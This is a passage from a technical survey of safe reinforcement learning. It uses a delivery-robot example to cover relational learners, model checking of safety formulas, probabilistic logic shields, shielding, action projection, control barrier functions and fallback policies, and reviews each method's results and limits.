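Driessens and Džeroski addressed this by running some episodes with a "reasonable" policy, such as a hand-written controller or a human player, and letting the agent learn from them as if they were its own. They tried this with two learners, the incremental tree and one that stored past examples and predicted a value by averaging their values, with more weight on the most similar examples. The second learner compared two situations by renaming the blocks so that those in the action matched, then counting the changes needed to turn one set of stacks into the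 other.

On the ten-block unstacking task, neither learner learned anything without help. The tree learner learned nothing useful from 100 perfect example runs and something from 500, but improved little after that. The learner that stored examples came close to the best policy after only five example runs, because it never forgot a high-scoring action. When the goal was to put one particular block on another, example runs helped both learners, but neither reached the best policy.

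Too many perfect examples could also slow learning down. When the goal was a single stack, the tree learner did not improve during its first 100 episodes if these were all perfect runs, probably because such runs contain only good actions and the tree learner has no bad ones to compare them with. Driessens and Džeroski suggested alternating example runs with the agent's own exploration, and asking for examples that start where the agent has failed.

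Perfect runs are also limited in what they can teach about safety, because they contain no bad actions and therefore no accidents. Once the examples end, the agent goes back to Boltzmann exploration, which picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/T), where T is the temperature. Suppose T is 0.2 and the agent is one move from the unstacking goal, where Q is 1 for the right move and 0 for the other 72. The agent picks the right move 67% of the time and each of the others 0.45% of the time. If one of those others would topple a stack, the agent would make that move about once in every 220 visits to that state.

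Driessens and Džeroski measured reward in these tests, not harm, and nothing in their blocks world can break. Their method shortens the period in which the agent acts almost at random. This may well prevent some accidents, but the method sets no limit on them.

### Rules that explain dead ends

Relational learners can also learn what actions do. In the blocks world, an action rule for moving block A from C to B might be:

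If clear(A), clear(B) and on(A, C), then move(A, B, C) results in on(A, B) and clear(C) with probability 0.9, and otherwise changes nothing.

Martínez, Alenyà and Torras used learned rules of this kind in *Safe Robot Execution in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2015) to help a robot avoid dead ends, which are states from which it can no longer complete its task. Suppose a robot has to set a table and moves a plate with a cup on it. The cup falls and breaks, and the robot can no longer find a plan that achieves the goal. It looks for the fact that makes planning fail (the cup is broken), then for the action effect that caused it. It can then mark that effect as dangerous: moving X while Y is on X may break Y.

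From then on, the robot looks for plans without that effect, such as lifting the cup off first. If it can't find one, it asks a teacher whether to take the risk. In tests on a robot task and a simulated problem from a planning competition, the method succeeded far more often than earlier methods on problems where they were likely to fail.

After one breakage, the robot applies the rule to every cup, bowl or glass on any plate. Like the delivery robot's rule for wet tiles, this rule may be too broad. If heavy pans never fall off, the robot will waste time lifting them.

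### Checking a safety formula without listing the states

An agent with action rules can also calculate in advance how likely it is to stay safe. Model checkers are programs that test whether a model satisfies a precisely stated requirement, but the standard ones need a separate entry or symbol for every object, so the number of states explodes. Yang, Raskin and De Raedt (2021), in *Lifted Model Checking for Relational MDPs*, presented pCTL-REBEL, which reasons about whole classes of states at once. Its requirements are formulas in probabilistic computation tree logic (pCTL), for example

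P≥0.5 [on(c, d) U≤5 on(a, b)]

U stands for "until". A state satisfies this formula if the agent can, with probability at least 0.5, put a on b within five moves and keep c on d until then. Keeping c on d is the safety requirement.

The calculation is value iteration on probabilities, without rewards or discounting. The program gives a value of 1 to states that already meet the goal and 0 to all others, then repeats the usual update once for each permitted move. A simpler goal is to put a on b, using moves that succeed with probability 0.9. If a and b are both clear, the probability of success is 0.9 with one move and 0.99 with two. If b is clear and a single block X is on a, the agent needs two successful moves, so the probability is 0.81 with two moves and 0.972 with three. These probabilities don't depend on which block X is or how many other blocks there are, so the program calculates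 them only once.

When the blocks' names don't matter, two states differ only in the heights of their stacks. Ten blocks then have 42 classes of states instead of 59 million states. In practice there are more classes, because a formula about blocks a and b requires distinguishing those two from the rest.

Yang and colleagues compared pCTL-REBEL with the established model checkers PRISM and STORM on one blocks-world formula, with a time limit of 30 minutes:

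| Program | Most blocks | Number of states |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 8 | 400,000 |
| STORM | 9 | 4.6 million |
| pCTL-REBEL | 15 | 66 trillion |

The running time of pCTL-REBEL also levelled off as the number of blocks grew. The method can even check formulas for an unlimited supply of blocks, as long as no single state contains more than a fixed number. In such a world, it took 7.1 seconds to check the formula about keeping block c on block d.

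This efficiency depends on objects being interchangeable. In another test, trucks had to deliver a box to a city. When trucks could drive between any two cities, pCTL-REBEL checked a formula in 0.7 seconds. When they had to follow a road map, it could handle at most eight cities within the time limit, because each road connects two particular cities and a rule about "any city" no longer applies. Checking formulas with no limit on the number of moves also became very slow as the calculation went on.

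A positive result shows only that some policy meets the requirement, and the agent's own policy may not. The result also depends on the model, which pCTL-REBEL doesn't learn. If the model assumes that moves succeed 90% of the time but they really succeed 70% of the time, the probability of at least two successes in three moves is 0.784, not 0.972. Yang and colleagues propose combining pCTL-REBEL with relational reinforcement learning, but they tested the program only on models they supplied.

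### Learning the safety rule from examples

Rens, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Safety Properties from Examples in Relational Domains*, tried to learn the formula from states that an expert has marked as safe or unsafe, instead of having someone write it. Their algorithm starts with a very general formula and gradually makes it more specific. At each step, it can add a fact, make two variables refer to the same object, replace a variable with a named object, or change "at some point" to "at every step". For each candidate, pCTL-REBEL works out which states satisfy it. The algorithm accepts a formula if all the safe examples satisfy it and none of the unsafe ones do. If a safe example fails to satisfy a candidate, the algorithm drops that candidate and all its more specific versions, because the example would fail to satisfy those too.

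Rens and colleagues tested this in a simulated chemical warehouse with stacks of water containers, rubidium containers and separators. Rubidium explodes on contact with water. In the first test, an example counted as safe if the agent could, within three moves and with probability at least 0.9, reach a state matching

{on(X, Y), on(Y, Z), rubidium(X), separator(Y), water(Z)}

The algorithm found this formula in every setting, even with four safe examples and no unsafe ones. It examined about 250 to 390 candidates on average.

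In the second test, a state was safe if two rubidium containers touched or two water containers touched. The algorithm's language had no "or", so it couldn't express this rule. From four safe examples, it produced formulas ranging from reasonably informative ones to one that required only that some object be on another. Without unsafe examples, nothing ruled out a formula that accepts almost everything. With eight safe examples and at least four unsafe ones, the algorithm found no acceptable formula. This is better than returning a wrong formula, because the designer learns that the language is too weak.

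Even the formula from the first test would be a poor safety rule. It requires only that some rubidium container be safely separated from some water container, so a warehouse with one such stack satisfies it even if another rubidium container sits directly on water. The language also has no "not", so it can't express the obvious rule that no rubidium container may ever touch water. The examples were also random descriptions that the target formula itself labelled safe or unsafe. A human expert might mislabel a state, and a single such mistake could make the algorithm reject the right formula.

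### Probabilistic logic shields

Uncertain facts are a further problem, because a camera may show that there is probably an obstacle ahead, while an ordinary logical rule needs to know whether there is one. Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, let the facts have probabilities. Their shield, a component that intervenes between the policy and the environment, doesn't block actions outright. It changes how likely the agent is to choose them:

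π⁺(a | s) = π(a | s) × P(safe | s, a) / P(safe | s)

Here π is the original policy and π⁺ the new one. P(safe | s, a) is the probability that action a is safe, which a logic program calculates from the sensor readings and the safety rules. P(safe | s) is the average of this probability over the actions the original policy might take. Actions that are safer than average become more likely, and the others become less likely.

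In Yang and colleagues' example, a car's sensors give a probability of 0.8 for an obstacle in front, 0.2 for one on the left and 0.5 for one on the right. If there is an obstacle in front, accelerating causes a crash with probability 0.9, so accelerating is safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. Assume that steering towards an obstacle always causes a crash, and that braking or doing nothing never does. The shield then changes the policy as follows:

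| Action | Original probability | Probability of being safe | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| Accelerate | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Brake | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| Steer left | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| Steer right | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.19 |

The probability of a safe step rises from 0.52 to 0.68. Yang and colleagues prove that the new policy is never less safe than the original, according to the probabilities that the program uses. But the car still crashes in about a third of such situations, and accelerating is still its most likely action. The shield also can't help a policy that has settled on one dangerous action. If the delivery robot always takes the short route, the formula multiplies that route's probability of 1 by 0.9 and then divides by 0.9, so the probability stays at 1.

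Yang and colleagues therefore add a penalty of −α log P(safe | s) during training, with the probability calculated for the new policy. The weight α is fixed, and nothing adjusts it to keep risk within a set limit. In the delivery robot example, the best policy always takes the short route if α is below 9 and always takes the long route if α is above 10.

The policy can learn through this shield. The formula is differentiable, so training can calculate how changing the network's weights affects the policy after shielding. The program also works out how safe every available action is, so the agent can learn that accelerating is dangerous without trying it.

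#### What the shield achieved

Yang and colleagues tested the method on three simple games in which the agent saw only images. In Stars it had to collect stars without walking into fires, in Pacman the fires moved, and in Car Racing it had to keep off the grass. They compared the method with unshielded PPO and with a shield that rejects unsafe actions. Both shields used the same imperfect sensors. The table gives total violations over 600,000 training steps, scaled separately for each version of a game so that 1 is the top of its range.

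| Game | PPO | Rejecting shield | Probabilistic logic shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stars | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Stars, with unreliable moves | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Pacman, one ghost | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Pacman, two ghosts | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Car Racing, smooth track | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Car Racing, winding track | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.17 |

The probabilistic shield had the fewest violations in five of the six versions and a slightly higher average return than the other two methods. The reweighting and the penalty both helped. Violations averaged 0.33 across the six versions with both, 0.49 with reweighting alone and 0.55 with the penalty alone. A larger penalty wasn't always safer. Raising α to 5 increased violations on the winding track to 0.77 and cut the return by more than half. Yang and colleagues chose the α that gave the fewest violations in each version, so a designer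 who can't run such trials might do worse.

The shield reduced violations, but many remained. In Pacman with one ghost, 0.65 corresponds to about 4,500 violations, compared with about 6,400 for PPO. One reason is that the shield looked only two moves ahead. With perfect sensors, looking three moves ahead reduced violations from 0.65 to 0.57, but evaluating the rules took eight times as long. Looking four moves ahead took 27 seconds per evaluation, and Yang and colleagues didn't train an agent at that setting.

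### More objects than in training

Supporters of relational learning say its main benefit is that what an agent learns with a few objects still applies when there are many. Džeroski and colleagues proposed reusing the results of earlier learning in new and more complex situations. Whether this works depends on what the agent has stored.

Suppose an agent learns to unstack three blocks and then faces a stack of ten. "Move a clear block from the stack to the floor" is still the right policy, but the values change. With three blocks, the goal is two moves away and the first move has a value of 0.9. With ten, the goal is nine moves away and the first move has a value of only 0.43. A tree trained only on stacks of three will predict too high a value, although it may still rank the moves correctly.

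Safety requires an accurate estimate of risk as well as a correct ranking. If each move has a 1% chance of toppling the stack, the risk is 2% with three blocks and 8.6% with ten. An agent with a 5% limit that learned the 2% estimate with three blocks could rely on it with ten and go well over the limit. An agent that has stored the 1% as part of an action rule can calculate the new risk before it starts, just as the delivery robot could when its new route had two wet tiles. A relational model is therefore better than relational values for applying a safety limit to more objects.

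The evidence that safety rules about objects transfer when the number of objects changes is encouraging but narrow. pCTL-REBEL can check one formula for any number of blocks, though it had difficulty with nine cities and a road map. In Pacman, the shield's rule is that a crash occurs if a ghost and the agent are in the same place at the same time. Because the rule doesn't refer to a particular ghost, the same program works with one ghost or two. The agent's neural network policy was trained separately for each version, so this test shows that the rule transferred, but not whether the policy would.

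### Where the predicates come from

All these systems depend on their predicates, the basic terms such as on, clear and fire. In Driessens and Džeroski's Tetris experiments, the tree learner could test whether a hole was covered, whether a block would fit and whether it would complete a row, instead of working from the plain grid. Those tests contain much of what a person knows about playing Tetris well. Research on tasks that agents describe with logical events has a similar problem. Yu, Ye and Zhuo (2023) note in *Reinforcement Learning with Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* that methods for learning such descriptions from experience tend to assume detectors that never make mistakes, which are hard to obtain in practice.

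When the designer knows which predicates matter, training the detectors can be fairly easy and safe. For Stars and Pacman, networks learned to detect fires with over 99% accuracy from 3,000 randomly generated images, so no agent had to walk into a fire. But small errors add up. If each detector is right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, all 12 detectors that the two-move shield needs are right 89% of the time, and all 40 that the four-move version needs are right only 67% of the time.

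A missing predicate is harder to deal with, because better detectors don't help. In Car Racing, the rules could refer to grass in front, on the left or on the right, but not to the car's speed. A fast car can slide onto the grass even if every action looks safe under the rules. Even with perfect grass detectors, the rejecting shield had more violations than PPO without a shield, 0.84 against 0.60 on the smooth track and 0.67 against 0.55 on the winding one. The probabilistic shield had fewer than either, 0.21 and 0.17. The developers think this is because it lets the agent act slightly unsafely and learn from the results, which means the agent had to drive onto the grass to make up for the missing predicate.

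## Shields, safety filters and teachers that work with any learner

A safeguard placed between the learner and the environment checks each action before it takes effect. The check doesn't depend on how the action was chosen, so the same safeguard can work with a learner that uses a Q-table, a policy network or a relational tree. But someone has to specify which actions are dangerous, because a learner that stores only values or policy parameters starts without this information.

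### Removing, replacing or moving an unsafe action

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, sort these safeguards by what they do to an unsafe action:

- Masking removes unsafe actions from the list before the agent chooses.
- Replacement lets the agent choose freely, then swaps an unsafe choice for a safe action. This can be a random safe action or the output of a failsafe controller. SOOPER's switch to its prior policy is a replacement.
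- Projection moves an unsafe action to the nearest safe one.

Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, write the projection of an action a in state s as

minimise ½‖â − a‖² over all actions â, subject to â ∈ A_safe(s).

The set A_safe(s) contains the actions that leave the agent able to stay safe at every later step. Markgraf and colleagues assume this set is convex, so that there is only one nearest safe action.

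Suppose the delivery robot is near the platform's edge and can safely move sideways towards it at up to 0.2 metres per second. Its policy outputs a forward speed of 1 metre per second and a sideways speed of 0.5. Projection keeps the forward speed and cuts the sideways speed to 0.2. A failsafe replacement might stop the robot. With masking, the policy could only have chosen sideways speeds of 0.2 or less.

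Projection needs a measure of distance between actions, and there is no obvious one between "take the short route" and "take the long route". Masking needs the whole set of safe actions, which may take too long to compute while the robot is moving. Replacement with a failsafe controller needs only a safety test for the proposed action and one action known to be safe.

Krasowski and colleagues compared the three on a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, using five learning algorithms. All three kept the systems safe, and replacement, the simplest, performed best on average. Both tasks consist of holding a system steady, so the ranking may not carry over to tasks where the best actions are close to the limit.

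The safety test in these methods must reject every dangerous action, even if it also rejects some harmless ones. It therefore needs a model that covers everything the real system might do, including the effects of noise and modelling errors. Krasowski and colleagues say that provably safe methods don't apply where no such model exists. Even when there is one, a car may have no action that rules out a collision caused by another driver, so designers often guarantee only that the agent won't cause an accident itself.

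### Computing a shield from a rule and a simplified model

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, showed how to compute a shield before training begins. One of their examples is a hot water tank that holds 100 litres. When the inflow valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second. Between 0 and 1 litres flow out per second at all times. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. The procedure has five steps:

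1. Write the safety rule in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G means "always" and X means "at the next step". G(level < 100) forbids overflow, and G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)) requires a valve that has just closed to stay closed for two more steps.
2. Build an abstraction, a simplified model that contains every change in the water level that could happen.
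3. Combine the rule and the abstraction into a game. One player picks the valve setting, and the other picks any change in the level that the abstraction allows. For the tank, this game has 602 states.
4. Start with all the states that obey the rule. Discard any state in which every valve setting could lead to a forbidden or discarded state, and repeat until nothing changes.
5. In each remaining state, permit only the valve settings that lead to another remaining state, whatever the tank does.

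The resulting shield doesn't let the valve open when the tank holds more than 93 litres. At 94 litres, three seconds of maximum inflow with no outflow would bring the level to 100. The shield also keeps the valve open below 4 litres, because closing it for three seconds could drain 3 litres. Checking only one second ahead would not be enough to detect either danger.

The abstraction does not include how much energy the heater uses at each water level. The learner, which can be of any kind, has to discover this by trial and error. The main attraction of shielding is that the designer has to model only what matters for safety.

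Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if some environment consistent with the abstraction could force a violation of the rule, whatever the agent did afterwards. But the abstraction has no probabilities, so a rare accident counts as much as a common one. With the rule "never fall", the shield would keep the delivery robot off the wet tile even if the robot would fall only once in a million crossings. The robot would earn 8 per delivery, the same as with Heger's worst-case values.

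The guarantee also no longer holds when the real system does something the abstraction rules out. If a faulty valve let in 3 litres per second, a shield that allowed the valve to open when the tank held 93 litres could flood the tank.

In the tests, the shields took at most about two seconds to compute. A simulated car with a shield never hit the walls, while the same learner without one was still crashing at the end of training. Shielded agents also learned faster in grid worlds and in the water tank. In the video game *Seaquest*, the shield prevented violations without changing the score, but it used the submarine's depth and oxygen levels directly from the simulator, while the learner had only the screen image. The grid-world abstractions were exact, so those results don't show how a shield performs with an inaccurate model.

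### Control barrier functions

A list of 602 states works for a valve with two settings, but a robot's speed can take any value. For such systems, engineers often use a control barrier function, h, which is positive in safe states and zero at the limit of safety. The filter permits an action only if

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes under that action and α is a positive constant. The condition lets h fall quickly when it is large, but only slowly when it is close to zero.

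Let h be the delivery robot's distance from the edge in metres, and let α be 0.5 per second. One metre from the edge, the robot may approach it at up to 0.5 metres per second. At 0.4 metres, the limit is 0.2 metres per second, the limit used in the projection example. A robot that started one metre away and always drove at the limit would keep getting closer without reaching the edge. After ten seconds, it would still be 0.7 centimetres away. Airaldi and colleagues' predictive controller applies a similar condition in discrete steps.

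The condition here is linear in the action, so finding the permitted action closest to the policy's action is a small optimisation problem that a computer can solve many times per second. A barrier filter therefore usually changes the policy's action as little as possible.

To evaluate dh/dt, the filter needs a model of how actions change the state. If a slip can push the robot towards the edge at up to 0.1 metres per second, the designer must subtract that speed from the approach limit. At 0.4 metres from the edge, the robot may then approach at only 0.1 metres per second, and at 0.2 metres it may not approach at all. If the real slip is stronger than modelled, the robot can go over the edge even with the filter on.

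The function h must also reflect what the robot can do. Distance alone is a valid barrier only if the robot can change its speed instantly. A robot that moves at 1 metre per second and brakes at 1 metre per second squared needs half a metre to stop, so at 0.4 metres no action can prevent a collision. Subtracting the braking distance from h solves this, but finding a valid h for a complicated machine is much harder. Markgraf and colleagues instead compute a set of states that the system can always remain in despite disturbances, and permit only actions that keep it there.

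### A teacher for unfamiliar states

García and Fernández's own two-stage method, PI-SRL, replaces the model with a teacher, which can be a person or a program. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* explains that the teacher must already perform the task safely but need not perform it well.

In the first stage, the agent copies the teacher. It stores cases, each with a state, the action taken there and an estimate of the state's value. When it reaches a new state, it finds the nearest stored state and takes the action recorded for it.

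In the second stage, the agent adds small random changes to its actions and keeps improvements. Before each action, it measures the distance from the current state to the nearest stored case. If the distance exceeds a threshold θ, the state counts as unknown and has a risk of 1, and the teacher acts until the agent returns to a known state. Known states have a risk of 0.

The amount of randomness determines how much risk the agent takes. Without any, the agent stays as safe as its copy of the teacher but learns nothing new, while adding more helps it discover better behaviour but takes it outside the known region more often. García and Fernández applied the method to parking a car, balancing a pole, hovering a helicopter and managing a simulated business.

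This definition of risk doesn't require accidents, because a state can be unknown without anyone having crashed there. But it assumes that every dangerous state is unknown. If the delivery robot has stored cases along a path 0.3 metres from the edge and θ is 0.5 metres, positions just beyond the edge are within the threshold, so the robot treats them as known and doesn't call the teacher. A smaller θ would fix this but cause more interruptions. The choice of distance measure also matters. García and Fernández used ordinary straight-line distance, which they acknowledge doesn't suit many problems, and tested only tasks where it had already worked.

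The teacher must also be able to recover from states its demonstrations never included. A pilot who has shown only gentle hovering may not be able to rescue a tumbling helicopter. PI-SRL needs no model of the dynamics, but it does need a competent fallback policy and a reliable way to tell when to use it.

### When nobody knows the probabilities

A shield that permits a small risk would suit the delivery robot better than one that forbids the wet tile, but it requires knowing how often the robot falls there. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) estimate such rates from samples and account for the estimation error.

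For each transition, their method computes an interval that contains the true probability with high confidence. It then assumes the worst probabilities within these intervals. The shield tracks a violation budget, which is the agent's remaining allowed probability of breaking the rule. At every step, it permits only distributions over actions for which the worst-case expected budget after the step is no larger than the current budget.

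Suppose the delivery robot's violation budget is 0.05 and the samples consist of 40 crossings of the wet tile. If the true fall rate is 0.1, the robot will fall at most twice in 40 crossings about 22% of the time. A shield that used the estimate 2/40 = 0.05 would let the robot take the short route on every delivery, and the robot would fall twice as often as allowed. The 95% interval for two falls in 40 reaches about 0.17, so the robust shield would permit the short route on at most 30% of deliveries, and the robot would fall on 3% of all deliveries. More crossings would narrow the interval and raise the permitted share.

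Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy the shield permits is safe during and after training if the true probabilities lie within the intervals. They also bound how much return the best permitted policy loses compared with the best safe one. The loss shrinks as samples accumulate, but this second result needs further assumptions about how much the abstraction leaves out.

The tests covered two versions each of three small problems: media streaming, a grid with bombs, and Pacman. They used an overall confidence of 95% and between 10 and 20,000 samples for every state-action pair. The robust shields met the required safety level except in a slippery version of Pacman, where the smallest samples left the intervals too wide for any shield to meet it. Shields built on plain estimates often missed the required level with small or moderate samples, though they frequently earned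 high rewards. The robust shields earned less at first, but their rewards approached those of a shield with exact probabilities as the samples grew. The results are averages over three random seeds.

The samples must cover every state and action, including the dangerous ones. In the experiments they came from a simulator, so the shield, like a pretrained critic, is reliable only to the extent that the simulated dangers match the real ones.

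### RECREG: learning the fallback as well

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) trains a task policy and a backup policy together, as Recovery RL does. The backup policy learns to minimise the probability of ever breaking the safety rule. When the task policy proposes an action, the shield estimates the probability of a violation if the agent takes that action and then follows the backup policy. If this probability is below a threshold εₜ for the current step, the agent takes the action. Otherwise the backup policy acts.

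The critic in Recovery RL estimates the risk of continuing with the combined behaviour of the task and backup policies, so it may rate an action as dangerous only because the task policy is likely to take an unsafe action next. RECREG instead checks whether the backup policy could still rescue the agent, which usually allows more actions.

The main theorem states that the probability of a violation stays below ε if the thresholds add up to at most ε and the backup policy is safe enough from the starting states. The proof doesn't depend on the task policy, so any learner could fill that role. It does depend on a correct risk estimate, and RECREG has three ways to get one:

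- In exact mode, the designer supplies the transition probabilities, and the guarantee holds from the first step of training.
- In model-based mode, the agent estimates the probabilities by counting. The guarantee holds with high probability once the agent has visited every state and action often enough.
- In model-free mode, the agent learns the risk directly with a critic, and the guarantee holds only once learning has converged.

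The number of visits in model-based mode grows in proportion to (H/ε′)² |S| log(|A||S|/δ), where H is the number of steps within which a danger must appear, ε′ is the permitted error, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and δ is the permitted chance of failure. With H = 10, ε′ = 0.01, 100 states, four actions and δ = 0.05, this expression is about 900 million, before multiplying by a constant factor. During these visits, the agent has to try unsafe actions before the shield can reliably block them.

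So only exact mode offers what Alshiekh and colleagues' shield offers, and it needs at least as much knowledge. The other modes need no supplied model, but they allow the agent to break the rule while it learns. To be safe from its first step, a Q-learner needs a model or a reliable fallback from somewhere else. Alshiekh and colleagues call this requirement unavoidable whenever the set of safe actions depends on the state.

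Goodall and Belardinelli report that RECREG reached the required safety level in almost all their tests on small problems, and that most exceptions were in the larger of these. They also compared exact mode with ProbShield, which uses the same knowledge but, like the robust shield, divides the permitted risk among the possible next states.

| Task | Required safety | RECREG: safety | RECREG: return | ProbShield: safety | ProbShield: return |
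|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 0.96 | 0.951 | −21.4 | 0.990 | −26.0 |
| Bridge crossing | 0.95 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 0.978 | 0.93 |
| Grid with bombs | 0.99 | 0.997 | 26.3 | 0.985 | 19.0 |
| Small Pacman | 0.99 | 0.997 | 0.995 | 0.993 | 0.966 |

Each method missed the requirement on one task, by no more than the paper's reported spread. RECREG had the higher return on all four tasks. In theory, ProbShield should do at least as well, because it can mix risky and safe actions to use the whole budget. RECREG's threshold, like SOOPER's switching rule, would never let the delivery robot onto the wet tile. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute ProbShield's lower returns to its larger set of choices, which makes learning harder.

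They also combined RECREG with the world-model system DreamerV3 and tested it on *Seaquest*. One rule required the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver, so the agent had to keep track of time. RECREG collected more reward than the other safe methods and had a low violation rate. In this version, its guarantee depends on the accuracy of the learned model.

### Which action gets the credit

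When a shield overrides an action, the learner has two actions and only one result. Suppose the delivery robot, as a Q-learner, proposes the short route, the shield sends it along the long one, and it earns 8. It could update its table in several ways:

- It could credit only the long route, which it really took. The short route then keeps its initial value. If that is above 8, the robot proposes the short route on every delivery and the shield has to intervene every time.
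- It could credit the short route with 8. The two routes then tie, which is harmless until someone removes the shield.
- It could punish the proposal, so that the short route's value drops below 8 and the robot learns to propose the long one.

Alshiekh and colleagues consider both crediting and punishing the proposed action. They warn that the shield must stay on after training in either case, because even with punishment the final policy may propose unsafe actions. Punishment can also distort learning. In their larger grid world, agents that received penalties settled on unnecessarily long paths. The only agent that found the best path received no penalties and gave the shield a ranked list of three actions, and the shield took the first safe one. The ranking also let the agent update several table entries after one step.

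RECREG gives a rejected action a value of zero and updates the executed action as usual. The convergence proof assumes that rewards are never negative, which makes zero the lowest possible value. In a task with penalties, zero could be higher than the value of every safe action, so the agent would keep proposing actions that the shield rejects. The media-streaming task has negative returns, so the proof covers it only if the designer first shifts the rewards upwards.

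Masking avoids the question of which action to credit but creates a smaller problem, because the agent never tries a masked action and so never updates that action's entry in the Q-table. If the table starts with high values, the maximum in the Q-learning update will pick that entry and pass its false value back to earlier states. The maximum must therefore be taken only over permitted actions.

A shield need not prevent convergence if the updates are consistent. The environment and the shield together form a new MDP, so a method that converges on ordinary MDPs also converges on this one. But the learner must observe the shield's internal state, such as how long ago the valve last moved. Otherwise the shield would seem to block an action at some times and allow it at others in the same state, and the Markov property would fail.

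Model-based learners have less trouble when a shield replaces their actions. A transition from state s through action a to state s′ is valid evidence about the environment whoever chose the action, so the agent can learn from every replacement as long as it records the action that really happened. If it records the action it proposed instead, its model becomes dangerously wrong. Suppose the robot crosses the wet tile 384 times and falls 38 times, and the shield then blocks another 384 attempts. Counting the blocked attempts as safe crossings would halve the estimated fall rate to 0.049, just under the budget. A relational learner would make the same mistake for every wet tile if it stored blocked steps as facts.

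As with a pessimistic critic, the learner gets no new evidence about an action that the shield always blocks, so it can't tell from the data whether the shield is too strict.

### Placing the safeguard in the policy or in the environment

Projection causes a problem for policy gradients because it maps many proposed actions to the same safe action. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing. When the delivery robot is 0.4 metres from the edge, its filter reduces sideways speeds of 0.5 and 0.9 to 0.2. Suppose the best speed is 0.1. Lowering the proposed speed from 0.5 to 0.45 doesn't improve the result, because the filter still outputs 0.2. The gradient for sideways speed is therefore zero, even though a better safe action exists. The policy can still learn to adjust its forward speed, which the filter doesn't change.

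A designer can put the projection in the environment or make it the last layer of the policy. Putting it in the environment requires no changes to the learning algorithm. The critic then evaluates the proposed actions, and a perfect critic would assign the same value to 0.5 and 0.9. An imperfect critic may smooth over this flat region and leave a slope that the policy can follow, so its errors can help. If the projection is the policy's last layer, the critic evaluates only the executed action, and training calculates how that action changes with the proposal. Here that change is exactly zero in the sideways direction, however accurate the critic is.

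Markgraf and colleagues prove that both arrangements have the same optimal value, and that for some algorithms with stochastic policies, including A2C, the two produce identical updates at every step. The updates match because these algorithms learn only the values of states, and the gradient uses the probability of the proposed action in both cases. The choice matters for methods such as TD3, whose policy outputs a single action.

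They tested both algorithms on a pendulum, a quadrotor, a building's energy system and a navigation task. With TD3 and no remedies, putting the projection in the environment worked about as well on the pendulum as putting it inside the policy. It worked clearly better on the other three tasks, because some training runs with the projection inside the policy never converged.

The usual remedy is a penalty proportional to the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions. For proposals of 0.5 and 0.9, the squared distances are 0.09 and 0.49, so the policy again has a reason to move towards the safe set. In the environment arrangement, the designer subtracts the penalty from the reward. Inside the policy, there are two options:

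- Adding the penalty directly to the training objective pulls proposals to the boundary of the safe set but no further. This worked best in navigation, where the fastest path runs close to the obstacles.
- Training a second critic to predict future penalties can bring the policy into the interior of the safe set. This worked best on the other three tasks, where safety and performance mostly coincide.

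With the better of these two remedies, TD3 with the projection inside the policy matched or beat the environment arrangement with penalties on all four tasks. The comparison used the best of four penalty weights for each method, so a designer who can't test several weights may see a smaller benefit. On the pendulum, a large penalty in the environment arrangement made performance much worse. For A2C, penalties improved performance on three tasks and slightly reduced it on navigation.

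Putting the projection inside the policy also took 3 to 12 times as much computing time, because training has to differentiate through an optimisation problem at every update. Markgraf and colleagues recommend projection in the environment as a strong starting point, especially where penalties are hard to scale, and projection inside the policy where the performance gain justifies the extra computation.

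## Direct comparisons between the classes

A shield can protect any learner, so a test of whether one class is safer than another should give every learner the same safeguards and prior knowledge. Researchers have only partly done this. The proofs about small CMDPs mostly concern model-based methods and value learning, while the experiments on simulated robots mostly compare model-based methods with policy search.

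### Regret and constraint violation

Theorists study problems small enough to give every state and action its own table entry. Let S be the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps in an episode and K the number of episodes. Regret is the total return that the agent loses while learning, compared with the best policy that meets the budget:

Regret = Σ [R(π*) − R(πₖ)]

Here π* is the best permitted policy, πₖ is the policy the agent uses in episode k, and the sum runs over all K episodes. A delivery robot that always takes the long route loses 0.5 per delivery, so its regret is 500 after 1,000 deliveries and keeps growing at the same rate. If regret grows more slowly than K, the average loss per episode shrinks to zero.

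Constraint violations can be totalled in two ways. Soft violation is the sum of C(πₖ) − d, so an episode under the budget offsets one over it. Hard violation is the sum of max(0, C(πₖ) − d), which ignores episodes under the budget. Suppose the robot takes the short route on odd-numbered deliveries and the long route on even-numbered ones. Its regret and soft violation are both zero, but its hard violation is 25 after 1,000 deliveries. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that soft violation can hide this kind of oscillation, which occurs in practice with Lagrangian methods.

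The alternating robot falls about 50 times in 1,000 deliveries, as does a robot that tosses a coin before each one. Soft violation is therefore a reasonable measure of total harm. Hard violation matters when each episode has to meet the limit on its own, as in a trial where each patient should face an acceptable risk.

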